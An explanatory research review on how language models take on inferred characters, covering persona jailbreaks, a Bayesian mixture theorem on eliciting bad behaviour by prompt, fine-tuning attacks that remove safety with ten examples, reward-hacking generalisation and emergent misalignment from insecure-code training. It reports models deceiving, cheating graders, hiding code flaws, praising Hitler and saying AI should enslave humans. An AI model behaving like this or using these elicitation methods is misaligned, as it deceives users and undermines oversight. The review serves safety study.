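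More recent work found that describing the user can change a model's answers even when the subject is harmless. *Who's Asking?* (2025), whose title begins with the same words as the earlier paper's, tested models on factual questions from people with different backgrounds. In 868 cases, a model claimed not to know something it had answered when the user wasn't described. One model refused to answer a retiree's factual question about Parkinson's disease, treating it as a request for medical advice.

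This effect can't explain persona jailbreaks on its own, because it usually works in the opposite direction. Llama 2 answered fewer harmful questions when its view of the user was worse. Most of the unpleasant self-descriptions that the researchers put in the prompt also made it answer fewer, and flattering ones rarely made it answer more, apart from a description of a curious person. If a model took a prompt about a human trafficker as information about the user, it should have refused more often.

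The model may still be taking the user for a novelist, since asking for a villain may suggest that the user is writing fiction, and this could make it more willing to answer all kinds of questions. But someone who asks for an angel seems at least as innocent as someone who asks for a demon, and the angel gave fewer harmful answers. The user's apparent innocence might help explain why role-play loosens refusals in general, but something else must explain the difference between roles.

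### Losing the Assistant's restraint

The last rival explanation is harder to dismiss. Developers train restraint into one character, the default Assistant, so any prompt that moves the model away from that character may weaken the restraint, whether the new character is a smuggler or a poet. The new character then wouldn't have to be a villain, and harmful behaviors would appear together only because the same restraint had been holding all of them back.

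This explains why models near the Assistant's end of the axis rarely gave harmful answers, and why harm increased with distance. It also explains some of the harm that appeared when the model had not been given a role. Lu and colleagues used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Talk about coding and writing mostly kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness drew them away. In one of these conversations, a lonely user told Qwen about plans to cut off contact with other people. Qwen endorsed the plans and promised to stay with the user forever. When the researchers kept Qwen's internal state within the Assistant's normal range, it encouraged the user to seek support from others.

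Nobody had told Qwen to play a bad companion, so obedience to a role can't explain this. The conversation doesn't show a general loss of restraint either, since Qwen didn't become racist or offer to launder money. It did the kind of harm a possessive friend might do, and it seems to have taken on the character that the conversation suggested. The researchers chose this example and a few others for close study, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

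Distance from the Assistant alone also produces behavior that isn't villainous. Lu and colleagues gave their models respectable roles and pushed them away from the Assistant by changing their internal states directly. With a moderate push, Qwen invented human biographies for itself. With a strong push, the models became mystical, and one playing a software debugger said it prayed to the god of the code. They were answering questions like "Who are you?", so we can't tell from these replies what they would have said about a crime. To test directly whether the push removes restraint, researchers could apply it without any role in the prompt and then ask the harmful questions.

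Existing results are evidence that the new character matters. Giving ChatGPT the role of "a good person" made its remarks less toxic than giving it no role, 0.06 compared with 0.11. The angel was as far from the Assistant as the demon but did less harm. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits, so the new character could still determine how the model then behaves. In that case, lost restraint and bundling each explain part of the result.

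The size of the second part depends on how the harmful answers are spread across subjects. Their published rates don't show this, because each one combines all 440 questions for one opening. Suppose a smuggler answers every question about smuggling and trafficking but refuses those about racism, while a petty tyrant gives a few bad answers on every subject. The two could have the same overall rate, but only the tyrant would show many kinds of harm bundled in one character.

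## Can bad behavior in a prompt make a model infer a bad character?

To test whether a model infers a bad character from bad behavior, a researcher can write a prompt that contains only examples of the behavior, such as a few pieces of bad advice, and then ask about something else. Unlike a persona jailbreak, the prompt must not name the character. If the model answers the new question as a bad person would, it may have inferred the character from the examples.

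Theorists had proposed that models make inferences like this before anyone studied persona jailbreaks. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and colleagues, 2021) argued that a model that picks up a task from examples in its prompt is implicitly inferring a hidden concept behind them. Andreas made a similar argument about inferring the author of a text. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues) applied this kind of reasoning to bad behavior in April 2023, seven months before the persona-modulation study.

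### A good component and a bad one

Wolf and colleagues describe a language model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved ($P_-$) and one well-behaved ($P_+$). The probability that the model writes a text *s* is then

$$P(s) = \alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. This is the earlier sum over characters, with all of them sorted into two groups. Once *s* is in the prompt, the weight of the ill-behaved component becomes

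$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\alpha\, P_-(s)}{\alpha\, P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\, P_+(s)}$$

So a prompt shifts weight toward whichever component was more likely to write it.

Suppose the ill-behaved component is a villain with a weight of 0.001 and the other is an honest assistant. The villain is ten times as likely as the assistant to write each sentence of bad advice. The villain's weight rises to about 1% after one such sentence, 50% after three, and 99% after five. The model then predicts that a villain will answer the next question, whatever its topic, even though nobody has mentioned a villain.

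The paper's main theorem generalizes this. If the ill-behaved component has any weight above zero and stays distinguishable from the other, then some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as that component. The number of sentences it takes is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the minimum amount, on average and on a logarithmic scale, by which each further sentence from the ill-behaved component favors that component. Behavior gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and $\epsilon$ is how close the model's score must come to the component's. In the villain's case $\beta$ is log 10, or about 2.3, and coming within 0.1 of his score takes 4.6 sentences, so five in practice. The number of sentences grows only with the logarithm of the villain's rarity, so making him a thousand times rarer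 adds just three. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which makes a behavior rare without removing it cannot protect a model from every prompt.

The theorem assumes very little in dividing a model's output into two components, since this is always possible, for instance by the sources of its training text. Distinguishability is a stronger assumption, because it requires that the next sentence from the ill-behaved component still be evidence for that component however much bad text has come before, though the authors show that this effect may fade slowly. The theorem also requires this component to stay bad whatever the prompt contains and to have nonzero weight, so it doesn't apply to a model that has completely lost a behavior.

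Wolf and colleagues define "ill-behaved" for one behavior at a time, which limits what their theorem can show about bundling. They divide the model into good and bad components separately for each behavior, such as politeness or honesty, and the proof doesn't require the rude component to be the one that lies. The theorem would still hold for a model in which every vice belonged to a different character.

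The authors also tested their predictions on Meta's Llama models. They had no natural way to extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. They then gave the original chat model more and more text written by this copy. The chat model turned disagreeable after about three sentences, and a standard prompt asking for good behavior delayed this by about one sentence.

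The estimates were more extreme than the numbers in the villain example. For the behaviors the researchers examined, the bad component started with a weight of less than one in 50 million, but each sentence multiplied its odds by roughly 150 or more. These figures are rough, and part of the multiplier may come from the copy's habits of phrasing, which would make its sentences easy to recognize whatever their moral content. When the researchers repeated the test on a pretrained Llama without safety training, $\beta$ was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out, because the behavior stands out more from everything else the model writes.

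In each test, the prompt and the measurement concerned the same trait, so the results show that a model can adopt behavior it has just read. The authors didn't test whether a disagreeable Llama would also have recommended tax fraud.

### Malice or carelessness?

The villain's weight grew so quickly in the example because the only other candidate was an honest assistant. In practice, other characters could also give bad advice. Suppose the model can also write as a careless adviser, who means no harm but never checks anything. He starts with a weight of 0.05, fifty times the villain's, and writes the same bad sentences as often as the villain does. The honest assistant has the remaining 0.949.

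| Bad sentences in the prompt | Villain, if the only rival is honest | Villain, with a careless rival | Careless adviser | Honest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1.7% | 82.7% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 1.9% | 96.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% |

Each bad sentence raises the probabilities of the villain and the careless adviser by the same factor, so the careless adviser stays fifty times likelier. A thousand such sentences would all but rule out the honest assistant, but the villain's probability still couldn't exceed 0.001/0.051, or about 2%. Behavior evokes a malicious character only if a malicious person would be more likely than a careless one to behave that way.

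A sentence that reveals intent can change this quickly. Suppose that after three pieces of bad advice the prompt includes a deliberate lie to cover up the damage, and that the villain is 20 times likelier than either of the others to tell it. His share rises from 2% to about 28%. A second lie raises it to about 89%, a larger total increase than any number of sentences that reveal only poor quality could produce.

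The ceiling also holds only if the careless adviser is wrong as often as the villain. Someone who never checks his facts will still be right some of the time. If he gives bad advice half the time and the villain always does, each bad answer doubles the odds that the adviser is the villain. After six bad answers in a row, the villain is slightly more likely, and after ten he is about 20 times as likely. An unbroken run of errors is therefore evidence of malice, even when each error looks innocent on its own. This could matter for fine-tuning, where a dataset may contain thousands of bad examples and no good ones.

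A model that inferred a careless adviser would still misbehave broadly, giving unreliable answers about headaches, contracts and mushrooms. But carelessness would not explain a proposal to rob a bank, which the fine-tuned model in OpenAI's example made. An experiment on whether models infer character from behavior therefore needs to record what kind of harm appears on new subjects, as well as how much.

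The villain's 2% is still about twenty times his original share. If the model's answers followed these proportions, a researcher who collected a few hundred replies would probably find several malicious ones. A model can therefore give occasional malicious answers to unrelated questions even if it mostly infers that the speaker is a fool.

A component could be something other than a character, such as a worksheet on which every answer is wrong on purpose. A model that inferred such a worksheet would also answer the next question badly, whatever its subject, because it had picked up the rule, not because it had inferred a bad person. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that behaves badly across many subjects after seeing bad examples has inferred a bad character.

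### How closely real models follow the formula

By 2024, researchers had shown that enough examples of bad behavior in a prompt can make a safety-trained model behave the same way. In the main experiment of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), the researchers showed Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions about itself as someone with a particular persona would, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. As the number of exchanges grew, the chance that the model would answer the next question in the same way rose slowly at first, then steeply, then leveled off.

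The villain's share follows the same shape, but the measured curve was more stretched out. In the best-fitting version of the model, evidence built up more slowly than the number of examples. With that adjustment, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that Bigelow and colleagues had held back from the fitting. Like Wolf and colleagues, they measured the trait that the examples displayed, so we can't tell from the close fit whether a narcissist inferred from his answers would also be dishonest or cruel.

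Other evidence suggests that models resemble Bayesian reasoners only to a limited extent. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used a simple consistency test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A Bayesian reasoner that fills in missing data with its own guesses should not, on average, change its predictions, because guessing adds no information. When Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did this with simple artificial data, their predictions sometimes drifted, especially over long runs. This can be true even if Bigelow and colleagues are right, because they fitted their curves to a model's average behavior. The percentages in the table illustrate the direction of the evidence's effect, and we shouldn't expect any real model to reproduce them.

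### From bad examples to unrelated questions

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues ran the experiment most like the fine-tuning result in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). They put narrow bad examples in a prompt, asked about other things, and reported that the examples can make a model misbehave broadly, with no change to its weights. This supports the idea that a model can infer a character from behavior. But the paper appeared in October 2025, after Betley and colleagues had found the effect in fine-tuned models, so no one could have used it in 2023 to predict emergent misalignment.

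The effect of broader examples can be compared with that of naming the character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models eight openly evil answers to general questions, leaving the system prompt unchanged. They then tested the models on 2,000 prompts sampled at random from real users' conversations. A judge model rated how evil each reply was from 0 to 100.

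| What the model received | Average evil score |
|---|---|
| A system prompt telling it to be evil | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 |

The eight evil answers also affected how the model replied to ordinary requests, but only about a third as much as telling it to be evil did. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had to infer a character from limited evidence. The character was also easy to infer, because a careless adviser doesn't give openly evil answers. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6), so the gap between the first and last rows is more trustworthy than the exact scores. The model could also have learned the rule "answer evilly" from the eight answers without inferring anything about who gave them.

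### Harmless facts about a terrible man

Berczi, Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by using examples that contained no bad behavior. In *In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation* (2026), they gave models short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, favorite music and daily habits. Each answer was true and innocuous, and none was enough to identify him on its own. The researchers varied the number of facts, then asked the model who it was and, in separate conversations, asked it unrelated questions. Another model scored the answers to the unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values.

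Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler after about six facts in the prompt, again following an S-shaped curve. Its alignment score fell at the same point and was between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. So a model may take on a character's name while keeping much of the Assistant's conduct, and how much it keeps varies between models.

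The main test used only five questions. On a wider set of 38, Llama's average score fell less, from about 91 to 74. Many of those questions, particularly the ones about AI and society, gave the model little opportunity to express the character.

A rule such as "give bad answers" can't explain these results, because the prompt contained no bad answers to copy. The model must have inferred who the person was from the facts, then inferred opinions of his that weren't in the prompt. This is the clearest evidence that a prompt can lead a model to make both inferences. But the first inference was easier here than it would be from bad behavior, because a few biographical details can identify one famous man, while a few bad answers about car repair fit many people.

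In the same study, the researchers also tried lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, taken from earlier work in which fine-tuning on narrow data had changed models' behavior broadly. In a prompt, even 90 of these examples produced essentially no change of character. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character that the model has already learned well in pretraining. Almost anyone might know the names of birds, so a list of them shifts very little weight in the mixture formula.

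The effect also depended on the combination of character and model. GPT-4.1 was less prone than Llama to adopt Hitler's views, but it was much easier to turn into the killer robot from the first *Terminator* film. A single example brought its rate of evil answers to about 44%, and with more examples the rate leveled off between 70% and 79%. Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples. When the prompt pointed instead to the later film, in which the robot protects people, both models gave evil answers at most 8% of the time. The two robots differ mainly in whose side they are on, so the result shows that the models can pick out the relevant detail.

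A model can take on an inferred character for only part of a conversation. When the researchers mixed facts about Hitler with ordinary answers from an AI assistant and put a formatting mark on the facts, the model mostly took on Hitler's character only for questions with the same mark. Marking the assistant's answers instead reversed the pattern. The model had apparently inferred two speakers and a rule for which one should answer. Bad conduct on one subject could likewise lead a model to expect a bad character only on that subject, if something else in the prompt suggests that a decent character handles the rest.

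### Inferring a character or taking a hint?

The models in these experiments may have inferred what the researchers wanted. In the comments on the study by Berczi and colleagues, a reader described trying something similar on Llama with 15 facts. In the two replies the reader quoted, the model remarked that somebody seemed to be assembling a profile and discussed what a person from that time and place might have thought about the roles of men and women, rather than answering as Hitler. The researchers replied that they had seen this too. They believe models often recognize that the user wants them to adopt a persona and then work out which one, and they call the effect in prompts "largely role-play".

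This weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. The model still has to infer the character from the facts, and it often then answers unrelated questions as that character would. But it may do so because it treats the examples as an implied instruction, in which case obedience could still explain the behavior. A fine-tuned model has no examples in the conversation to treat this way, so if prompted characters depend on implied instructions, they are a poor guide to what fine-tuning will do. Berczi and colleagues say their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned characters look less like deliberate acting than prompted ones do.

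They also found signs that prompts and fine-tuning affect the same thing. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then placed answers typical of an AI assistant in its prompt. These answers restored 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. One would expect this if more training gave the character a higher starting weight, making it harder for the same contrary evidence to overcome. Before anyone reported emergent misalignment, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) had already suggested in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* that fine-tuning might merely change how readily a model uses what it already knows. That would explain why examples in a prompt can bring back behavior that safety training had suppressed.

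Li and colleagues disagree that fine-tuning evokes a general evil character. In their models fine-tuned on insecure code, evil answers were concentrated on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Putting the eight evil answers in a prompt produced no such concentration, and in three of the four models the less similar questions got somewhat worse replies. But they measured similarity to the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen. Measuring similarity to the eight answers instead would show whether prompted models also give fewer evil answers to questions less like their examples.

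## What had fine-tuning experiments shown before emergent misalignment?

Before the first report of emergent misalignment in February 2025, several teams had found that fine-tuning a model on narrow data could change its behavior on topics well outside that data. Models trained on false answers to some questions became less truthful about unrelated ones, and models trained on partisan answers about one political issue took the same side on others. These results suggest that training can change a group of traits together. But none of these teams showed that training on one kind of harm made a model produce quite different kinds without being asked, and in some experiments the training may only have made the model refuse less often.

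### True and false answers to unrelated questions

The closest precedent concerned truthfulness. Andreas had argued that a language model infers who is writing. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models also sort authors into groups. A news agency and a public health agency may write about different subjects, but both are usually accurate and write formally. A model that identifies the group can predict that a member will be right even on a subject that member has never discussed. The researchers use the word "persona" for what the members of such a group have in common.

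They tested the idea on Alpaca, an open instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They fine-tuned one copy of Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and another copy on false answers, then tested both on the remaining 164. The training questions gave no factual help with the test questions. For example, knowing that blood type doesn't shape personality doesn't help anyone judge whether one cold day disproves global warming. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

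| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate list of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

In a harder test, the researchers left one group of questions at a time out of the training data: common misconceptions, specialist subjects such as law and health, or falsehoods such as myths and conspiracy theories. Each time, training on true answers to the other questions improved Alpaca's truthfulness on the missing group almost as much as training on every group did.

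Alpaca could have improved by learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues point out is often correct because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption. Partly for this reason, they also tested the models on 83 questions from a separate list of misconceptions. Training on false answers carried over to these questions better than training on true answers did. It lowered truthfulness by more than 23 points, while training on true answers raised it by only about five, which is within the margin of error.

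As controls, the researchers used two ordinary question-and-answer datasets, cut to the same size as the training set, to test whether practice at answering questions was enough to make Alpaca more truthful, and it wasn't. Training on one of them, TriviaQA, lowered truthfulness from 39.0% to 24.4% even though its answers are correct. That fall was half as large as the one caused by training on false answers. Perhaps trivia questions teach a model to accept the premise and answer briefly, which works badly when the premise is wrong. Some of the drop to 9.8% after training on false answers may likewise have come from the format of the training, and not from a shift toward less truthful authors.

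Joshi and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with examples in the prompt. Ten true answers in the prompt made little difference, but twenty made Alpaca substantially more truthful, as did fine-tuning on 5% of the data. Fine-tuning on 20% worked as well as on 80%. These quick gains fit better with the idea that Alpaca could already imitate a truthful author and needed only a cue to do so. If it had been learning the answers one by one, more data should have kept helping. The results are also early evidence that, for truthfulness, fine-tuning changes a model in much the same way as a prompt does.

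The character that Alpaca took on after training on the false answers, like the careless adviser, may have meant no harm, since the answers were plausible errors that many people believe. The researchers measured only truthfulness, so their results don't show whether this copy of Alpaca also became rude, callous or willing to help with a crime.

Javier Rando co-wrote both this paper and the persona-modulation study that came out the following month, so he was working on trained and prompted characters at about the same time.

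### Traits spread when authors are consistent

If models group authors by what they have in common, the groups should depend on the models' training text. Joshi and colleagues tested this by training a small network from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each equation began with a label for its author and used one of four invented operators. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If addition was the true meaning, an author who used it would combine 3 and 2 to get 5, while an author who used the false meaning would get 1.

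The network's training data showed three authors using all four operators and another four authors using only three of them. The researchers then tested how the network predicted those four would use the missing operator. In one version, each of the first three authors was consistent across operators, with two usually right and the third usually wrong. The network then predicted that each of the other four would be as truthful with the missing operator as with the three in the training data.

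In the other version, the first three authors were each right about only two operators, with little overlap. The network no longer generalized in any clear way. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful of the four new authors, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

Since the true meanings were random, the network could learn only which answers tended to come from the same authors, not what truth is. This suggests that harmful behaviors come bundled to the extent that the same people display them in the training text. The experiment gives no reason to expect all of them to be equally closely linked. The training text may include many authors who are both racist and sexist, but fewer who write insecure code and also admire dictators.

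The researchers could also recover both the true answer and the false one from the network's internal state just before it answered, whether or not the author was truthful. Recovering either answer was far more reliable than recovering the answer to an unrelated calculation. The network apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that fit the author. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer the model gives, which would explain why so few examples are enough. But the experiment used explicitly labeled authors and involved no fine-tuning, so it supports the explanation for Alpaca's behavior only indirectly.

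### Political opinions that move together

People's political opinions come in bundles, so they are a good test of whether training a model on one can shift the others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single subject in American politics, such as immigration or race. They removed training questions that touched on the study's other five subjects and had the answers written without naming their political side.

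Both models' answers usually shifted in the same direction on the other subjects too. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. The researchers scored each model from −1 (all answers left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), and some shifts came close to the maximum of 2. When they trained Llama on less data, a hundred examples about gender and sexuality were enough to shift its answers on race and the economy, though a hundred right-leaning examples barely changed its answers on immigration.

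GPT-4 had both written the training answers and judged the results, so its judgments might have been based on partisan phrases from its own answers. To check, Chen and colleagues gave the models the political compass test, which has 62 questions written by people and its own scoring method. Left-leaning training moved both models toward the libertarian left, and right-leaning training moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever subject they had been trained on.

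This is close to strong bundling, since the models saw a sample of one sort of person's opinions and then produced the rest. But the researchers' prompt asked for a distinct political position, so the model had to take a side, and the training influenced which one. The study can't show whether the model would have brought up politics when asked for a recipe, which is the kind of spread that volunteered harm requires. Partisan opinions are also not a kind of harm, and they are probably much more closely correlated in the training text than most vices are.

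### Ten examples of obedience

The best-known fine-tuning result of 2023, from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), was about compliance. The researchers wrote ten short examples that gave the model a new identity whose main trait was total obedience. None of the examples contained anything harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on these examples and gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage that received a 5, before and after training, for this dataset and three others.

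| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of the obedient identity | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Ten openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

In the top row's experiment, a system prompt describing the obedient identity was present during both training and testing, and the test instructions followed the same format as the training examples. The fine-tuned model therefore didn't have to infer which identity to adopt, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seems that a character spread from ten harmless examples to every kind of harm.

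The prompt alone was not enough. Before training, neither model gave any replies that earned the top rating when given the same description of the identity. Training made them adopt a character that they had not adopted before. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the change was gradual, with the share of harmful replies rising from 7.3% after three passes through the examples to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. In terms of the mixture model, training could have raised the starting weight of the obedient character, so that the same prompt brought it out.

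A follow-up study of Llama-2-7b-Chat weakens the objection about the prompt. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on the same ten examples. They report that the model stayed about as harmful without the system prompt, but they don't give the figures.

They also found that, in the original model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different internal states from the middle layers onward. Training on openly harmful examples blurred this difference in the upper layers, while training on the obedient identity left it almost intact. So the internal states of the model with the new identity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model complied anyway. We would expect this if the training had changed which character was answering. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that the model learned to begin by agreeing,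 since the ten examples taught that too.

Qi and colleagues measured only compliance, so their result concerns weak bundling. Even this weak bundling may come from obedience, since a perfectly obedient character will help with fraud or harassment without any interest in either.

### Lost refusals without a new character

The lower rows of the table suggest another explanation. The Alpaca and Dolly datasets contain ordinary instructions with helpful answers, are used to make models more useful, and don't portray a villain or an obedient servant. Yet one pass of training on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that models forget some of their safety training when they learn something else, or that training for helpfulness makes them less likely to refuse.

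Several kinds of harm can therefore increase together without the model taking on a bad character. The increase was also uneven in much the same way across both models and all the ordinary datasets. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning became easier to elicit than other categories. One explanation the researchers offer is that the original safety training protected some subjects less well than others. This is more likely than the model having taken on a criminal, politically ambitious character.

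Erosion probably doesn't explain the whole effect of the obedient identity. Ten examples did far more damage than tens of thousands of ordinary ones, which suggests that their content mattered, although the number of passes and the system prompts also differed between the datasets. Adding ten examples of refusals to the ten about the identity cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful replies from 87.3% to 13.0%. The refusals may have been evidence against an obedient character or repaired the safety training directly, and a compliance rate doesn't show which.

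### From one kind of bad conduct to another

An early experiment tested whether training a model on one kind of bad conduct produces another. It used reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scoring's designers didn't intend. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of tasks that rewarded such behavior. In one set, the model scored well by agreeing with whatever opinion the user expressed. The researchers then tested it on four new sets, which offered more serious opportunities to cheat.

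On average, the trained model cheated 2.6 times as often on the new tasks as it had before training. The increase ranged from one percentage point on a task about handling email to 19 points on one about choosing code. Fine-tuning on ready-made examples of cheating also increased cheating on new tasks, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0. Putting twenty examples in a prompt had a similar effect without changing the weights.

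The researchers explain this without assuming the model adopts a character. They let the model write private notes before answering, and after training it more often used them to consider what the user believed and how someone would grade the answer. Thinking about what the grader wants helps with cheating on many tasks, so the habit could spread even if the model had no concept of a dishonest person. The same explanation would not predict that the model becomes cruel or praises a tyrant when nobody is grading it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) later cited both this work and that of Joshi and colleagues.

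Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that fine-tuning can teach a model to recognize a kind of writer when its developers want it to learn a rule. They fine-tuned models to judge which of two answers followed an instruction better. One model trained on Python programming reached 84% accuracy on American history. But when a question offered $100 for a wrong answer, such models often preferred the wrong answer, as if they were judging what a person who wanted the money would say. The researchers concluded that the models favored answers that sounded like a typical voice on the internet. They acknowledge that the result may not apply to models that write their own answers, since theirs only chose between answers.

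The nearest match to emergent misalignment appeared in the same month as the first report of it, too late to have shaped many people's expectations. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 false answers to trivia questions. They then gave the models 150 provocative prompts on topics like religion and gender. Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. In one case, a model asked to comment on the importance of feminism replied that men are superior to women. The training data contained no insults or prejudice, so the false answers seem to have led to bad values.

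This would be strong evidence for bundling if the researchers had also trained a model on 100 true answers. They compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, but harmless training can also change toxicity. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found that a small amount of training on data with no hostile purpose significantly changed the toxicity of several open models.

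The scoring may also have exaggerated the effect. Vaugrante and colleagues scored each provocative prompt together with its reply, and they report that similar training in another experiment made models answer very briefly. An offensive prompt affects the combined score more when the reply is short, so shorter replies could raise the score even if they were polite. This could explain some of the average increase, but not the comment about feminism.

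In that other experiment, dishonesty hardly spread. The researchers trained four models on 1,500 trivia answers, including 300 false ones that were all about one subject, such as geography. GPT-4o then gave false answers to 64.7% of new questions on that subject and only 3.0% on the others. The other three models showed the same pattern. Alpaca, trained only on false answers, had become less truthful across many topics. GPT-4o had also seen 1,200 true answers, so it had to imitate a speaker who lied about one subject and was honest about everything else.

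Ordinary data doesn't always confine a trait in this way. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers with about 50 times as many ordinary instructions, and Llama's opinions still shifted on subjects outside the partisan data. Most of those instructions were unrelated to politics, so they were little evidence that the speaker was neutral. The true trivia answers, by contrast, were evidence that the speaker was not a liar in general. The amount of good data may therefore affect a trait's spread less than whether that data shows the same speaker behaving well where the bad character would not.

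## What did emergent misalignment show about characters?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025; later version in *Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained chat models to write insecure code and found that the models then volunteered harmful responses in conversations unrelated to code. Strong bundling predicts this result. The researchers also ran controls that most earlier fine-tuning studies had lacked, and these make it likely that the training did more than weaken the models' refusals. But the models misbehaved only some of the time, and much more on some questions than on others, so the training had not simply replaced the Assistant with a villain.

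### Insecure code and innocent questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for ordinary help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that it didn't mention. They then asked the models open questions about other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the models recommended fraud or violence, suggested dangerous activities to a bored user and wrote that AI should enslave humans. They often named Hitler or Stalin as inspiring historical figures. GPT-4o gave answers like these about 20% of the time, and had never done so before the training.

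That 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked after the fact for bringing out interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had registered in advance. Both figures measure how often the model gave harmful answers to questions that didn't call for them.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, worded to avoid suggesting harm. One was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A copy of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker would go after the person with a gun. GPT-4o also became more misaligned on all six of their tests. The largest increase was 23 percentage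 points, on deception, compared with 13 on the unfinished sentences. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the model may treat hiding a flaw from a user as a kind of deception. If so, the character it took on was more deceptive than generally villainous.

### What the controls ruled out

In one control, models were fine-tuned on the same coding tasks with secure answers. The bundling hypothesis predicts no change of character in this case, because a decent programmer writes secure code. The resulting models showed no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning in general nor practice at writing code explains the misalignment that followed training on insecure code. Ruling out fine-tuning in general matters because, in experiments by Qi and colleagues, training on ordinary instructions had been enough to weaken refusals.

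Another control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a security class. A decent assistant would agree to that. In terms of the mixture formula, a malicious programmer is much more likely than a decent one to slip a flaw into a customer's program, but hardly more likely to write one for a teacher who wants it. The examples are therefore weak evidence about who is writing, and bundling again predicts no change. The model trained on them showed no misalignment on the standard questions.

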